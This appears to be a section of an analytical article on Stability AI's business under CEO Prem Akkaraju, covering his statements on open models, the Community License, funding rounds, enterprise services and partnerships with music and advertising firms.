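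Hardware complicates the choice because Qwen-Image, at the usual two bytes per weight, takes up about 40 GB, too much for most home graphics cards unless the user compresses it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is much easier to run, which was a good reason to accept the Community License and its restrictions in 2024. That reason weakened once FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, a small model without those restrictions, became available.

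## What Akkaraju has said about open models and revenue

Because businesses can now get capable image models under the Apache License, Stability AI has to give large companies other reasons to pay. Since becoming chief executive, Akkaraju has said much more about those reasons than about open models. He has apparently never commented publicly on the Community License or its $1 million limit.

Stability AI's posts about the license don't establish Akkaraju's own views. He is responsible for the policy, but he didn't sign the July 2024 post, and nothing in it shows what he thought of the license. He probably didn't choose the revenue limit from scratch, since the membership that Stability AI introduced under Mostaque used the same figure. He might have discussed the license in a fireside chat on Stable Diffusion 3 with Nick Ni of the chipmaker AMD, but the summary on The AI Conference's *Prem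 Akkaraju* page mentions only the technology and AMD's hardware.

### The promise of June 2024

Akkaraju made his clearest statement about open models on 25 June 2024, the day Stability AI (2024) announced his appointment. He promised that the company would "continue to release the most cutting-edge open models for the community" and, in the same sentence, that it would meet "the overwhelming demand for AI solutions from large-scale corporations". He didn't explain how corporate sales would pay for the open models, or mention the dispute over SD3 Medium.

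Akkaraju promised "the most cutting-edge open models" without defining "open" or saying whether people could use the models commercially without paying. His promise could mean Stability AI's best models, or just better open models than anyone else's. Stable Diffusion 3.5 fitted the first meaning, but Stable Audio 3.0 did not, because its Large model was private.

Sean Parker, the new executive chairman, went further in the same announcement, committing himself to "the open-source principles that Stability AI was built upon" and saying the investment would support open-source, open-access and open-weight models. But the four areas for growth he listed were managed tools for developers, custom models for companies, production software and consumer applications. He didn't list licensing published weights as a separate business, though some of those applications might need a license.

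### "Triple digit growth"

At Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco on 9 December 2024, Akkaraju said Stability AI now had "a clean balance sheet, no debt, nothing" (Hays 2024, *Stability AI's new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing*). He claimed "triple digit growth" but declined to disclose revenue. Hays described the business as now focused on licensing and its API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software request images from Stability AI's servers so the company can charge for each one.

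Triple-digit growth means something at least doubled, but the report doesn't specify what, or over what period. The research firm Sacra estimates that revenue rose from $8 million in 2023 to $50 million in 2024, an increase of 525%. Elsewhere on the same page, it puts quarterly revenue below $5 million, or less than $20 million a year. Growth from $8 million to just under $20 million would also be in triple digits, so Akkaraju's claim is consistent with either estimate.

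When asked how bad things had been before Stability AI's rescue, Akkaraju said Apple had come closer to bankruptcy in 1997. He also said the people he negotiated with had seen that Stability AI's technology "was too important to the ecosystem to fail". This is the closest he has come to putting a financial value on the wide use of Stable Diffusion. If he was right, years of downloads, mostly by people who paid nothing, had helped persuade investors and creditors to save the company.

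### From models to services

In March 2025 the advertising group WPP bought a stake in Stability AI for an undisclosed sum and agreed to use its models in client work. In Stability AI's (2025) announcement, Akkaraju said it was time to bring "our models and workflows to even more brands globally". A workflow here is a series of steps built around a model, such as turning one photograph of a shoe into versions with different backgrounds and lighting. The company described itself as "open" in the unsigned part of the announcement, but Akkaraju didn't use the word.

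He returned to workflows that July in an interview with the Financial Times. Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI is developing a legit 'opt in' artist marketplace* quotes him as saying the company had "customized workflows on top of our model" that provided much of what people wanted. This suggests that customers value what the company builds around the model, which would leave it something to sell after giving the model away, though he was talking about features, not prices. He again claimed "zero debt". He also cited MercadoLibre, a Latin American online marketplace, where he said AI imagery in product pictures had brought "double-digit increases" in click-throughs, but he gave no sales figures.

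Much of the interview concerned training data. The journalist asked about a version of Spotify for AI training, and Akkaraju said the company was working on a marketplace where artists could offer their work and get paid. The comparison with Spotify fits open weights badly because nobody can count the pictures made on private computers the way Spotify counts plays. Paying artists when a developer trains on their work would avoid that problem and is closer to what Akkaraju described.

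Akkaraju said Stability AI currently used "free-to-use data, as well as some bespoke license deals". Getty Images and several artists have been disputing in court whether much of the company's earlier data was free to use. PetaPixel's *Stability AI Wants a Spotify-Type Model for Images and AI Training Data* (2025) reported that Getty accused the company of using 12 million of its pictures without permission. A corporate customer might reasonably worry about being sued as well.

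Stability AI addressed that worry in August 2025, when it launched Stability AI Solutions, a service for large companies. "What's needed is a partner, not just a platform," Akkaraju said in the announcement. The company offered custom models and workflows, and staff to help customers use them. For example, a business could train a model on its own mascot and run it on its own machines or through Stability AI's servers.

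The service also includes indemnification, a promise to cover certain legal claims against the customer. The Community License doesn't offer this, so a company with cautious lawyers has a reason to pay Stability AI even if it could get a similar model for free.

### Tools for musicians and filmmakers

By 2026 Akkaraju was talking mostly about the entertainment industry. When Stability AI (2026) announced a $76 million funding round on 25 August, he called it "an affirmation of our vision where generative AI empowers every producer, musician, and storyteller". He described the company's staff as "creative people making tools for creatives" and said the investors brought "expertise, credibility, and direct connection to artists" as well as capital.

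On 29 September, at TheWrap's AI Creator Day, a conference at the University of California, Los Angeles, he said, "I find it incomprehensible creating creator tools without creators" (Cheng, 2026, *Stability AI CEO*). According to the article's headline, he also predicted that within a year the company's tools will be essential to making all music. That is hard to believe, since people can still make music without them.

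Akkaraju was already interested in entertainment in June 2024. He had come from a visual effects company, and that month he predicted a "real convergence of generative AI and studio content". He also promised open models then, but he didn't mention them in the remarks quoted from any of these later occasions.

### How free weights might lead to paid work

Akkaraju has never set out in full how free models would support a paid business. The logic probably starts with developers, who download the weights for free, learn how the model works and build tools for it. He stated part of this in June 2024, when he said the company's "unique developer network" was one of the things that attracted him to the job, but he didn't say the network brought in customers.

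Some of those developers later outgrow the free license, and by then paying may be cheaper than replacing the model, retraining every fine-tune and retesting the product. This step is an inference from the license, and Akkaraju hasn't described it.

Open models can also lead to revenue without any user's business growing. An engineer at a large company can test the weights for free, because the Community License treats trials as non-commercial, and then ask the company to pay for wider use. In the unsigned part of the June 2024 announcement, Stability AI claimed downloads from "hundreds of major enterprises". It is again an inference that many of those trials led to sales.

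Either route can end with the company selling a license, hosting, a custom model or support. Akkaraju has talked about corporate demand, workflows and partnership, and has been much more explicit about these sales than about how free models lead to them. In Sacra's account of the business, developers start with free copies and move to paid hosting as their applications grow.

The customers Akkaraju has named fit the second route better than the first. WPP and MercadoLibre were large companies long before Stable Diffusion existed, as were the later partners Universal Music, Warner Music and Electronic Arts, so none of them started out as a small business using free weights. Their engineers may have known Stable Diffusion because it was free, but the companies could also have come through Akkaraju's and Parker's contacts in entertainment.

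The first route may not bring in much. Suppose 10,000 small businesses build on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 100 of them eventually pass the limit. If half of those switch to Qwen-Image and the other half pay $30,000 a year each, Stability AI earns $1.5 million a year. That would cover less than a week of its spending in late 2023, which was reportedly $8 million a month. The customer numbers and the price are invented, but the real figures would have to be much higher for the growth of small users to support the company alone.

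Revenue from services is also vulnerable, because another firm can build workflows on an Apache-licensed model and sell them to the same advertising agency. Sacra warns that Stability AI could end up as a low-margin supplier as rival models become equally good. The newsletter article *Stability's Open-Source Trap* likewise argues that the openness behind Stable Diffusion's popularity exposed how hard it is to build a business on an open model. It treats the move toward corporate customers as the real test, and says success would show other independent developers a way to survive.

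### The $76 million round as evidence

The August 2026 round brought the total raised since Akkaraju's appointment to $232 million, including two rounds of share sales and some convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The notes don't necessarily contradict his claims of "no debt", since the company may have issued them after he made those claims or converted them beforehand.

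The new investors included Electronic Arts and the three largest record companies, Universal, Warner and Sony. Electronic Arts, Universal and Warner already worked with Stability AI. Dina (2026), in *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model*, dates the Universal partnership to October 2025 and the Warner partnership to November 2025, and notes that Sony had announced no comparable partnership.

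Record companies may invest for reasons besides profit. They want AI developers to pay for the music they train on, and a stake in a company that does so could give them some influence over how the technology develops. Futurum Group's *Stability AI's $76M Bet* interprets the round as a deliberate attempt to bring rights holders together with a company that trains on their licensed work. Such an investment could make sense for Universal even if the Community License never earned much money.

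Earlier backers' decision to invest again is better evidence for the business as a whole. Coatue, Greycroft, Parker and Eric Schmidt all put in more money, and they presumably knew the company's revenue. But they had earlier investments to protect, which makes their confidence a little less convincing. Stability AI didn't disclose a valuation, so outsiders can't tell whether these investors paid more per share than before.

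None of this shows how much the company earns from licenses. Akkaraju has given no figure, and the funding announcement contains none. According to the business database Endole, Stability AI's UK company has filed group accounts for 2024, but Endole's summary lists turnover only as under £54 million, which is compatible with both of Sacra's figures. Even total revenue wouldn't show license income, because a customer that pays for hosted images may have no interest in downloading weights.

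### Whether Stability AI is leaving open models behind

HyperAI Super Neural's *Stability AI's Enterprise Pivot* interprets the launch of Stability AI Solutions as the company's shift from champion of the open-source community to commercial service provider. Sacra similarly describes a transition from open releases to paid services with safety filters. The company's descriptions of itself support both accounts. In March 2025 it said it developed "cutting-edge open models in image, video, 3D, and audio". By August 2026, in the version of its funding announcement distributed to newspapers, Stability AI (2026) called itself a maker of "purpose-built AI products for professional creatives" and wrote that its work "expands beyond the models themselves". It planned to spend the new money on creative products, applied research and professional services, and didn't mention further open releases.

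But Stability AI has kept publishing weights while signing corporate deals. One of those deals, with Arm, whose chip designs are in nearly all smartphones, produced the open release of Stable Audio Open Small in May 2025. According to Sacra, the model has 341 million parameters and can generate up to 11 seconds of sound on a phone in under 8 seconds. Arm had an obvious interest in a model that anyone could run on its technology. Stability AI's news page also lists work with NVIDIA and AMD to make Stable Diffusion run faster on their hardware, which helps those chipmakers most if people run the models themselves.

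Stable Audio 3.0 is stronger evidence because it came a year later, after the push into corporate services. Stability AI's funding announcement called it "a family of open-weight music models", though only three of the four models had open weights. In December 2026, the company's home page still listed a self-hosting license alongside the API and partnerships.

The company depends less on open models than it used to, but Akkaraju has kept his promise to continue releasing them. It is harder to call them "the most cutting-edge" now that the company's best audio model is private and its open image models are two years old.
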